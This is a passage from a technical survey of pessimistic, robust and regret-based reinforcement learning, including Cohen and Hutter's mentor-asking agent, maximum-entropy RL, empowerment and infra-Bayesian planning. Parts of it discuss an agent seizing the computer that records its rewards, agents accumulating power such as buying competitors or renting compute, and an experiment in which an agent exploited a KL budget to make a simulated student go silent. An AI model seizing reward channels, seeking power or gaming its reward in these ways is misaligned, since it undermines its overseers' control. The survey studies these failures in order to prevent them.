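The designer doesn't need to know what $E$ is, but the required pessimism can be extreme. If the truth starts with a weight of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, then keeping the risk below 1% requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. At $\beta = 0.99$ the formula gives no guarantee. Letting the mentor make every decision for a long period would help by raising that weight. At a weight of 0.9, a $\beta$ of about 0.99999 is enough.

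Cohen and Hutter conclude that, as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, if the models in $\mathcal{M}$ are complex enough to identify such actions. They also conclude that, with the same probability as in the theorem, an event that has never happened is useless to the agent as a means to anything else, because no plan that causes it has a positive worst-case value.

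### How far the premises hold

The proof assumes that the model class contains both the true world and its variant $\mu_E$. If the true world is missing, every selected model may wrongly treat a dangerous action as safe, and then even the worst case among them will not reveal the danger. Cohen and Hutter address this by making the class very large. Using the set of all semicomputable models (roughly, everything a computer program could simulate) would make the assumption almost harmless.

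The weights become harder to compute as the model class grows. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when the model class is very simple, and such a class is the least likely to contain the true model. A small class also protects against fewer events, because none of its models can detect the complicated ones.

The agent depends on its mentor more than the vanishing probability of asking for help suggests. It asks whenever every action might be disastrous, which may be when the mentor is least sure what to do. Cohen and Hutter note that mentors may fail to recognise sequences of actions that lead to disaster, even if they would never take one by accident. The theorem also doesn't cover events the mentor has already caused, so a single careless act by the mentor can remove the protection against the agent repeating it.

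These requests could continue for a very long time. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For a fixed $\beta$, only finitely many events are simple enough to make the agent stop and ask, but the theorem doesn't limit how many years could pass before the last of them occurs.

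Some reliance on a mentor seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They find an exception when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues builds on that exception and gives a stronger performance guarantee than Cohen and Hutter's. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and then goes their own way, so an irreversible mistake counts against the agent for good. The agent follows its own choice only if the mentor has made the same choice in a similar situation, and otherwise asks. Both the number of questions and the total shortfall in reward grow more slowly than the number of steps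 $T$, roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, this still means asking about half the time, ignoring constants. The method also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to an unsolved problem in machine learning, the reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs.

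Cohen and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate the mentor and then keeping a reward-seeking agent close to it fails in new situations. Developers often fine-tune language models this way, and a designer might hope to use the method to avoid the intractable planning. But a careful imitator can't be sure what the mentor would never do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to many acts the mentor would never take, especially simple ones, and the agent can then exploit them.

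They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 per conversation. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. It used much of its limit in the first few turns, after which silence was the predictable continuation. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than this agent's 89% of the time.

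The experiment shows that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that few teachers would choose, though the behaviour was only unhelpful. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the mentor gives that action, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. If one leading model gives an action zero probability, the imitator cannot take that action. But they had no tractable way to build this imitator either, so they couldn't test it.

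### Power with and without precedent

Suppose Cohen and Hutter's agent could take over the computer that records its rewards. If nobody has done this before and $\beta$ is high enough, the theorem applies and the agent probably won't do it. Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument for this case. The agent should find it plausible that its reward is whatever number the operators enter, and also plausible that its reward reflects how satisfied they are. Taking over the computer has a high value under the first hypothesis and a low value under the second. If $\beta$ is high enough for the agent to consider both, it plans for the lower value. Cohen and Hutter don't consider the matter settled, and they demand more rigour from reassuring arguments like this one than from worrying ones.

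The theorem gives the agent no reason to avoid forms of power that the mentor already exercises. If the mentor ran a business before the agent took over, hiring staff, buying competitors and lobbying officials may all have precedents, and the agent may do these things better than the mentor did.

Reaching a new amount of something familiar, such as holding more than a million dollars for the first time, is also an unprecedented event. The agent should therefore avoid crossing simple thresholds like this one. But if every available action might cross the threshold, it asks the mentor, who may well cross it.

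The coin example shows how this can happen. Let $E$ be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour heads. A mentor tossing a fair coin would probably never cause $E$, but with the agent in charge $E$ is certain to happen eventually. The safety theorem still holds, so for $\beta$ close to 1 the mentor almost always makes the choice that first causes $E$. The agent's ordinary choices bring the observer close to 99%, and an ordinary choice by the mentor then takes the observer past it.

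The precedent rule and the return requirement block different ways of gaining power. Buying a competitor may have a precedent but be impossible to undo, so only the return requirement would stop it. Taking temporary control of a network may be reversible but unprecedented, so only the precedent rule would stop it. An agent bound by both rules would do neither, but it could still rent a few more computers every month, as its mentor used to.

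## Randomised policies and the value of many actions

A robust agent may randomise to protect itself against nature. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a widely used training method, the agent randomises because it earns a bonus for being unpredictable. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) argued in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this bonus also protects the agent against some changes in the transition kernel. The bonus also makes states with many actions more attractive, so their result seems to link robustness with keeping options open.

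### A bonus for unpredictability

If an agent chooses action $i$ with probability $x_i$, the entropy of its choice is $H(x) = -\sum_i x_i \log x_i$. This is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum of $\log n$ if it chooses among $n$ actions with equal probability. A maximum-entropy agent adds $\alpha H(x)$ to its reward at every step, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

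Suppose a state has $n$ exits worth $u_1, \dots, u_n$. The agent maximises $\sum_i x_i u_i + \alpha H(x)$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $x_i \propto e^{u_i/\alpha}$, and substituting this back gives the state's "soft value":

$$V = \alpha \log \sum_i e^{u_i/\alpha}.$$

If every exit is worth $v$, the sum is $n e^{v/\alpha}$, so

$$V = v + \alpha \log n.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, four exits worth 0.6 each score 0.739 and beat a single exit worth 0.7, even though the agent will collect only 0.6. The bonus is much smaller when one exit is clearly better than the rest. The earlier hub, with exits worth 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, scores only 1.01, because the agent takes the best exit 86% of the time.

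The bonus grows without limit as the number of actions increases, so at the same $\alpha$ a state with 1,100 worthless exits also beats the exit worth 0.7. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a similar example in which an action is any number between −1 and 1. In the first of two states, a tenth of this range gives a reward of 1 and the rest gives −20. In the second, every action gives −1. With $\alpha = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the soft values of heading for these states are −0.603 and −0.304, so the agent chooses the second state, where it is certain to lose 1. An ordinary planner would value the same two choices at 0.99 and −0.99.

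### Why unpredictability can protect

The link with robustness is easiest to see when nature changes rewards. Suppose nature can lower the value of exit $i$ by $\delta_i$ (or raise it, if $\delta_i$ is negative), subject to

$$\alpha \log \sum_i e^{\delta_i/\alpha} \le \varepsilon.$$

The worst case for a policy $x$ is then exactly $\sum_i x_i u_i + \alpha H(x) - \varepsilon$, which is the maximum-entropy objective minus a constant. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, nature can lower the value of a policy that always takes one exit by 0.2, but that of a policy that mixes equally over four exits by only 0.061. Mixing over four exits worth 0.6 each therefore has a better worst case (0.539) than always taking one exit worth 0.7 (0.5).

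*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that divides the sum by the number of actions. Nature can then lower every exit by the full $\varepsilon$, and the bonus becomes $\alpha(H(x) - \log n)$. Four exits worth 0.6 each now score no more than a single exit worth 0.6. Both versions favour the same policies if every state has the same number of actions. When the numbers differ, extra exits of equal value help only if nature must divide its budget among them, as in the earlier examples with blocked exits.

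### The theorem for changed dynamics

For changes in the transition kernel, Eysenbach and Levine consider episodes of $T$ steps with positive rewards and $\alpha = 1$. Let $p$ be the kernel during training and $\tilde p$ the kernel nature picks. For a policy $\pi$, nature may pick any $\tilde p$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \sum_{a,s'} \frac{p(s' \mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t,a)}\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

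The ratio is large when nature makes a likely transition unlikely. Their argument shows that the policy's expected return under every such kernel is at least

$$T \exp\Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t \tfrac{1}{T}\log r_t + H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big] - \varepsilon \Big).$$

The proof writes the return under $\tilde p$ as an average over training episodes, each weighted by how much more or less likely nature makes it. It then takes logarithms and twice uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This separates the rewards from the changes in probability. The bound then follows from the same trade-off between nature's budget and the agent's entropy as in the reward case.

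The published inequality omits the $-\varepsilon$ and can't hold in general without it. In a one-step problem with two actions that both lead to the same state and earn 1, the return is 1 whatever nature does, but the inequality without $-\varepsilon$ gives a lower bound of 2 for a policy that chooses between them by tossing a coin. Counting the policy's entropy as part of the return, as the published version does, raises the return only to 1.69. Ashlag and colleagues subtract the budget in their own bounds and note that earlier work neglected either the budget or $\alpha$.

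The set of possible kernels depends on the policy, because the average runs over the states that the policy visits in training. Changing the transitions from a rarely visited state therefore uses little of the budget. In an ordinary robust MDP, the set is the same for every policy. The size of the budget also depends on the policy, since in Eysenbach and Levine's proof it is at least the policy's total entropy over an episode. They therefore recommend a larger entropy coefficient to get a larger set.

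The bound can be extremely loose, so a low bound is not evidence that a policy is fragile. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with four actions whose outcomes are certain, and every step earns 1. The return is 10 for any policy and any kernel. For the set to contain even the training kernel, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $10\log 4$. At that minimum, the bound is 10 for a policy that chooses at random and about 0.00001 for a deterministic one.

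The theorem also applies to a different objective from the one developers normally train on. To maximise the bound, the agent has to use the logarithm of the reward, plus a bonus $H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$ for unpredictable transitions. With this second bonus, the objective rewards exposure to unpredictable transitions as well as keeping options open. The bonus makes no difference if the dynamics are equally noisy everywhere. Otherwise, computing it requires a good model of the dynamics.

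Some simple disturbances fall outside the set. If nature makes a possible transition impossible in a state the policy visits, the ratio is infinite, so no budget is large enough for the set to include a new wall across a previously open path. In a worked example with normally distributed noise, the set excludes a shift in the average next state unless nature also makes the noise wider. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that maximum-entropy learning may not be robust to more standard sets, such as KL balls.

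### Tests with obstacles and moved targets

Their 2021 experiments nevertheless included obstacles. They trained agents to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot arm, then placed three blocks, each 3 cm wide, across the usual route. The agent trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 had learned many routes and often got past the blocks. The agent trained with a coefficient of 0.00001 always used the same route and almost always hit them.

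In another task, the arm had to put a peg in a hole, and an optimiser searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly every time after small shifts. When the hole moved 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and neither agent succeeded after larger shifts. On tasks where the masses of objects changed, maximum-entropy learning with a large entropy coefficient did at least as well, over five random seeds, as two methods designed for robustness.

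These results support the idea that an agent with several ways of doing a task can cope when one of them fails. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because a blocked route lies outside the set of dynamics it covers and the experiments, as described, used ordinary rewards without the logarithm.

Ashlag and colleagues compared this kind of randomness with a bonus for state entropy, which rewards the agent for spreading its time over many states. An agent can randomise its actions and still stay close to one path, but a state-entropy bonus encourages it to use different paths. They trained agents on an empty grid and tested them with new obstacles, using 25 random seeds and 200 episodes per policy. For each method, they chose the largest bonus that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%. When a large wall blocked part of the grid, agents with a state-entropy bonus did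 much better than those with only an action-entropy bonus. When small obstacles were scattered everywhere, action entropy alone had a slight advantage. State entropy also helped with large obstacles in the puck task, though its advantage could disappear when agents estimated state entropy from only a few trial runs.

Their theory would not have predicted all of these results. They prove a lower bound for state entropy under changed dynamics, and adding action entropy weakens that bound without enlarging the set of kernels it covers. Yet action entropy often helped in their experiments, and they added some to their state-entropy agents to keep training stable.

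Randomness can hurt performance where a task leaves little room for error. Zhang and colleagues compared SAC, a maximum-entropy algorithm, with PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a realistically modelled quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. When they modified SAC to ignore the entropy bonus wherever it seriously distorted the estimated values, it improved on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. This suggests that the bonus caused at least part of SAC's poor performance on them.

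The benefits may also extend beyond changes in dynamics to noisy observations. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, found a relationship between entropy bonuses and robustness to such noise in chaotic systems.

### Penalties that reproduce the worst case

Ashlag and colleagues prove that no bonus or penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal kernel can equal the effect of worst-case dynamics in general. If every reward is the same, changing the kernel cannot change the return, so the bonus or penalty would have to be zero for every policy and kernel, which rules out an entropy bonus.

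An exact penalty must therefore depend on the rewards or values. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, derive one for sets that limit the size of the change in each row by an $L_p$ norm. For an sa-rectangular set with radius $\beta_{sa}$, the robust Bellman equation becomes

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \gamma \beta_{sa}\,\kappa(v) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar p_{sa}(s')v(s') \Big\},$$

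where $\kappa(v)$ measures how widely values differ between states. For $L_1$ sets it is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. The equation assumes that nature can move probability between any two states, and that the radius is too small to make any probability negative.

If the radius $\beta_{sa}$ is the same everywhere, the penalty is too, and the robust agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one. In the earlier backup example, the robust agent did change its choice, because nature could use only each action's own successors. If the radius is larger for unfamiliar actions, the penalty discourages the agent from choosing them.

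For an s-rectangular set, the penalty also depends on how evenly the agent spreads its choices. With Euclidean distance, it is $c\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$, where $c$ combines the discount factor, the radius and the spread of values. An agent that always takes the same exit pays $c$, and one that chooses equally among $n$ exits pays $c/\sqrt{n}$. So $n$ exits worth $v$ have a robust value of

$$v - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

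At $c = 0.3$, four exits worth 0.6 each have a robust value of 0.45, while a single exit worth 0.7 has a robust value of 0.40. A robust agent can therefore prefer more exits even when each is worth less, as a maximum-entropy agent does. But the robust value never rises above $v$, however many exits there are, whereas the soft value $v + \alpha\log n$ grows without limit as $n$ increases. A robust agent therefore has no reason to prefer 1,100 worthless exits to one worth 0.7 if the same penalty $c$ of 0.3 applies in both places.

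The policies also differ. Kumar and colleagues show that the robust agent chooses only among its best few actions, those whose value is above a threshold. A maximum-entropy agent gives every action some probability, however bad.

### Counting outcomes with empowerment

The entropy bonus counts actions even if they all do the same thing. Four doors into one room earn a bonus of $\alpha \log 4$. Empowerment instead measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, credit Klyubin and co-authors with introducing it in 2005, and define it as

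$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{x} \, I(A; S'),$$

where $A$ is an action or sequence of actions drawn from $x$, $S'$ is the later observation, and the mutual information $I(A;S')$ is how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

If outcomes are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The traveller in the port with ten ferry lines has an empowerment of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. The boat adrift could reach any of ten destinations but cannot influence which one, so its empowerment is zero. Noise lowers empowerment. A switch with two positions gives 1 bit if it always works, but only 0.53 bits if it produces the wrong result 10% of the time.

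Empowerment therefore distinguishes outcomes the agent can choose from those it is merely exposed to, but it ignores their value. Four doors into different traps count as much as four good exits. POWER, by contrast, depends on the returns an agent could obtain under many reward functions.

Learning about the environment can raise empowerment. Suppose one button opens a door and another closes it, and the agent thinks each button is equally likely to be the one that opens it. Its empowerment is zero until it finds out which is which, and 1 bit afterwards. Salge and colleagues cite a proof that better information about the current situation never lowers average empowerment. An agent that wants control therefore has a reason to learn, but the proof does not show that curiosity leads an agent to seek control.

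### Does reducing uncertainty lead to keeping options?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue for that further step. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward over them. A related agent, Self-AIXI, learns partly by predicting its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that such agents seek power both because it helps them earn reward and as a direct result of reducing uncertainty.

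Earlier work proved that Self-AIXI's expected return approaches the optimum if its models and policies include the right ones. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that the KL divergence between the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, $\zeta$, goes to zero. This doesn't follow from the result about returns alone, because two equally good policies can choose different actions.

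Their next step is algebra. Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that uses an approximate model of which actions led to an outcome. With their definitions, it satisfies

$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i, \zeta_i).$$

Reducing the divergence raises the left-hand side only by making the estimate of empowerment more accurate. Empowerment itself does not change, although they interpret the increase as the agent gaining control. For example, an agent in a corridor with one exit can learn to predict its own actions perfectly. Its variational empowerment then reaches the maximum possible there, which is zero bits, and the equation gives the agent no reason to move to the hub.

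The conclusion about power-seeking is therefore an interpretation, not a theorem. Hayashi and Takahashi call their results "primarily conceptual" and report no experiments. They illustrate the conclusion with a choice between two regions with the same short-term reward, one with many actions and one with few. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region with many actions, but this example assumes the motive that the argument was meant to derive.

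They also treat curiosity and empowerment as nearly the same drive. Salge and colleagues distinguish them, because an agent that maximises empowerment can be satisfied in a place it knows little about if it has enough control there. They also note that rewarding an agent for predicting its future well tends to lead it into stable, predictable environments. An agent that only wanted to reduce its uncertainty might therefore choose the corridor.

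## Averaging, regret and infra-Bayesian planning as alternatives

In the hub-and-corridor example, the worst-case planner chose the corridor when exits could fail with probability up to 0.4 at the hub and up to 0.1 in the corridor. A planner that averages over the possible kernels would go to the hub. If all failure probabilities within these ranges are equally likely, the hub's best exit fails 20% of the time on average and the corridor's exit 5%, so the hub is worth 0.80 and the corridor 0.665.

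A planner who follows minimax regret would also go to the hub. Regret is the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy for the true kernel would have earned. The planner solves

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \Big[ \max_{\pi'} R(\pi',P) - R(\pi,P) \Big].$$

Minimax regret planning minimizes the largest gap, across kernels, between a policy's return and the best return possible under the same kernel. Suppose one failure probability applies to all the hub's exits. The regret from choosing the hub is largest when the hub fails 40% of the time and the corridor never fails, because the agent gets 0.60 instead of 0.70. The regret from choosing the corridor is largest when the corridor fails 10% of the time and the hub never fails, because the agent gets 0.63 instead of 1.00.

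| Measure | Hub | Corridor | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case value | 0.60 | 0.63 | Corridor |
| Average value | 0.80 | 0.665 | Hub |
| Maximum regret | 0.10 | 0.37 | Hub |

If the hub's exits could fail independently, its maximum regret would be 0.20, because the exit worth 0.8 might be perfectly reliable when the best one isn't. The agent would still choose the hub.

The averaging result depends on the distribution. A planner prefers the corridor if the hub's average failure rate under that distribution is above 33.5%.

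Minimax regret also depends on the options that the agent turns down. If we add a tunnel worth three times the hub's failure probability, the tunnel is worth 1.2 when the hub is at its worst and nothing when the hub is perfectly safe. For an agent that must pick one place, maximum regret is now 0.60 at the hub, 0.57 in the corridor and 1.00 in the tunnel. Adding the tunnel therefore makes the agent switch from the hub to the corridor, even though it won't use the tunnel. An unused option never changes how a worst-case or averaging planner ranks the others.

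### Training against an adversary

Researchers who train agents in simulation face the same choice of rule when they decide which environments to train on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matches three training methods to the three rules. Domain randomisation draws environments at random and corresponds to averaging. Minimax adversarial training uses a second learner to build environments that minimise the agent's return, and corresponds to the worst-case rule. PAIRED, the method the paper introduces, approximates minimax regret.

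A minimax adversary does best by making the task impossible. In a maze, it can wall off the goal, so every policy fails and the agent has nothing to learn from. Robust planning has the same weakness if the uncertainty set includes a transition kernel under which every policy earns zero. If no kernel in the set gives less, every policy has a robust value of zero. Minimizing regret avoids this problem because even the best policy earns zero under that kernel, so every policy has zero regret there.

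Dennis and colleagues give an example with two policies and two environments. One policy earns 0 in both environments, and the other earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A worst-case planner picks the policy that always earns 0, even though its maximum regret is 100, compared with 1 for the other policy.

Averaging can go wrong too. In another example, one policy always succeeds and earns 75, while five others average 80 between them but don't all succeed in every environment. Whatever probabilities the planner gives the environments, at least one of the five has a higher average than the reliable policy.

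They prove that minimax regret avoids both mistakes under certain conditions. Suppose every outcome is a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of rewards within either class. Suppose also that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is smaller than the gap in every environment, because it and the best policy either both succeed or both fail. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret at least as large as the gap, so a planner who minimises maximum regret won't choose it.

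Computing regret exactly requires the optimal policy for every environment, so PAIRED estimates it by comparing two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. An adversary builds an environment, and each agent tries it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it. When the environments are mazes, the adversary gets no reward for an impossible one, since both agents fail. If faster solutions get higher returns, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

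Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed, with ten trials for each of five training runs.

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED did best, though its agents still failed most of these trials. All three methods transferred well to much easier tests that changed only the number of obstacles, except that the minimax adversary did worse with 50 obstacles.

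They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop while an adversary pushed on its joints, with the adversary's strength rising from a tenth of the robot's to equal it over 300 rounds of training. From then on, the minimax adversary kept the robot's reward at zero, while PAIRED's adversary left the task solvable. The PAIRED robot also coped better with changes to its mass and the friction of the ground. These results show what can happen when nature is too strong, but they aren't evidence against worst-case planning over a set that a designer has limited sensibly.

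### Approximating regret

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can't train the protagonist any further. Many later methods have no antagonist and score environments using the agent's own performance. For example, PLR generates environments at random and replays those with high estimated regret, and ACCEL also makes small changes to those environments.

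Training can stall even when regret is computed exactly. If a level hides the goal behind one of two identical doors, no policy can avoid some regret there. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show that once regret on every level is within the best achievable bound, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve, so the agent stops learning on other levels where it could. Their refined rule keeps the minimax regret guarantee and also improves performance on those other levels. In their experiments, agents trained with it continued to learn.

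*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studies mazes in which the agent sometimes needs a key to open a locked door. Few random mazes require the key, and they become rarer as the mazes get larger. The paper's generator therefore builds each maze as the agent explores it, which makes it easier to tell which parts of the maze caused difficulty. In eight training runs per method, it outperformed the earlier methods on these mazes, and its lead grew as the training mazes increased from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Training took about four times as long.

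Unsolvable mazes were also a problem for the new regret estimate, which relies on the agent's predictions of its own success. An overoptimistic prediction can give an impossible maze a high score. Mead and colleagues fixed this by scoring any maze the agent had never solved as zero, which also discards mazes that are solvable but very hard.

Some researchers have replaced regret with "learnability", which is $p(1-p)$ for a level that the agent solves with probability $p$. It is highest for levels the agent solves half the time and zero for impossible ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts this score, but Mead and colleagues found that it worked poorly in the key mazes.

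Regret-based training can also protect against failures in rare cases, to which averaging gives little weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that may learn a proxy for the intended goal, such as going to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually is. Only levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals. When these made up 1% of levels, agents trained by domain randomisation still learned the proxy, while those trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal. In most of the experiments, the adversary selecting the training levels chose the distinguishing ones far more often than they occurred by chance, because pursuing the proxy caused regret in them.

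### Hypotheses that leave things open

All of these rules, like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, need a set of possible environments that contains the true one. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, presented it in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP as a way to handle worlds too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe exactly.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. It corresponds to a set of kernels, namely all those that have the features it describes. The agent puts a prior over these sets. In the simplest case, it takes the worst case inside each set and averages the results:

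$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_i} R(\pi,P),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the set $\mathcal{P}_i$. With a single set, this is robust planning. If every set contains just one kernel, it is ordinary Bayesian averaging.

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the hub. One allows a failure probability of up to 0.4 and has weight $w$, and the other allows up to 0.1 and has weight $1-w$. Both allow up to 0.1 in the corridor. The hub is then worth $0.6w + 0.9(1-w)$ and the corridor 0.63, so the agent goes to the hub unless $w$ exceeds 0.9. A worst-case planner that pools the two sets chooses the corridor, however small $w$ is.

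Using a prior also keeps hopeless environments from affecting the choice of policy. If 5% of the weight goes to a hypothesis under which anything can happen and every policy has a worst-case value of zero, that hypothesis adds zero to every policy's value. It would affect the choice only if some policies had a better worst case under it than others.

### Carrying value forward

An agent that updates a set of kernels in the obvious way can abandon its plan. The courier by the lake did this by switching from the boat to the road after waking up in the west.

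The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping track of what each kernel would have paid if the agent had observed something else. Before learning the shore, the courier had an even chance of starting in the east and earning $1-p$ by sailing, where $p$ could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. After waking up in the west, the courier still counts $\tfrac12(1-p)$ for each possible $p$. Sailing is then worth

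$$\min_{p} \big[ \tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) \big] = 0.5,$$

while the road, which pays 0.4 for certain, has its worst case at $p = 0.9$ and is worth

$$\min_{p} \big[ \tfrac12 \times 0.4 + \tfrac12(1-p) \big] = 0.25.$$

The courier sails, as planned. With this update, the courier can think again each morning and still get 0.5, without a binding commitment.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the general rule. Each member of the set is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a scale and $b$ is an offset. It gives a reward function $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, the update is

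$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)f]\big).$$

The first part keeps only the histories in which $L$ occurs, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. A member that assigned $L$ a low probability therefore has less influence on later choices. The second part adds the value of the histories that $L$ rules out. The agent then rescales the whole set, which doesn't change how it ranks policies. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

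The drawback of consistency is that the offset depends on the agent's rewards and on what it would have done in the situation that didn't arise. Two agents with the same initial set and the same observations can therefore end up with different sets if they have different goals.

### How quickly such an agent can learn

Theorists test the approach by asking how fast an agent can learn which of its hypotheses is true. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) sets up the basic problem as a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, with no states to move between. Each hypothesis gives every arm a set of outcome distributions. On each round, nature picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for the chosen arm, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

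Regret here measures how far the agent's reward falls below what someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, rather than below what the best choice in hindsight would have earned. If the true hypothesis allows failure probabilities of up to 0.4 at the hub and 0.1 in the corridor, the benchmark is 0.63 per trip, even if the hub never fails.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, explain why they chose the easier benchmark. In some robust MDPs, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. With their benchmark, they prove that total regret over $T$ episodes is at most about

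$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T},$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The best earlier bound was about $H^2 (SAT^2)^{1/3}$. For ten states, five actions, ten-step episodes and a million episodes, the new bound is about a fifth of the old one, ignoring constants and logarithms. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

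*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one kind of bandit. The arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The learner keeps a summary of the outcomes it has seen. It scores each arm by nature's worst response, but gives less weight to responses unlike any in the summary. It is therefore pessimistic about responses similar to those it has seen and optimistic about others. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome differs too much from the summary, then updates the summary and chooses again.

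This happens only about $\log T$ times, and total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate. An earlier version that played each arm for a fixed number of rounds had regret of about $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is 10,000 for the earlier version and 1,000 for the new one. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the shape formed by all distributions over a finite list) or letting the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). The simplex result is discouraging for planning, where an action's outcome is usually one of a finite list of next states. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm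 is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard. Problems with only a few separate arms remain easy, because standard algorithms for adversarial bandits solve them.

### A first experiment

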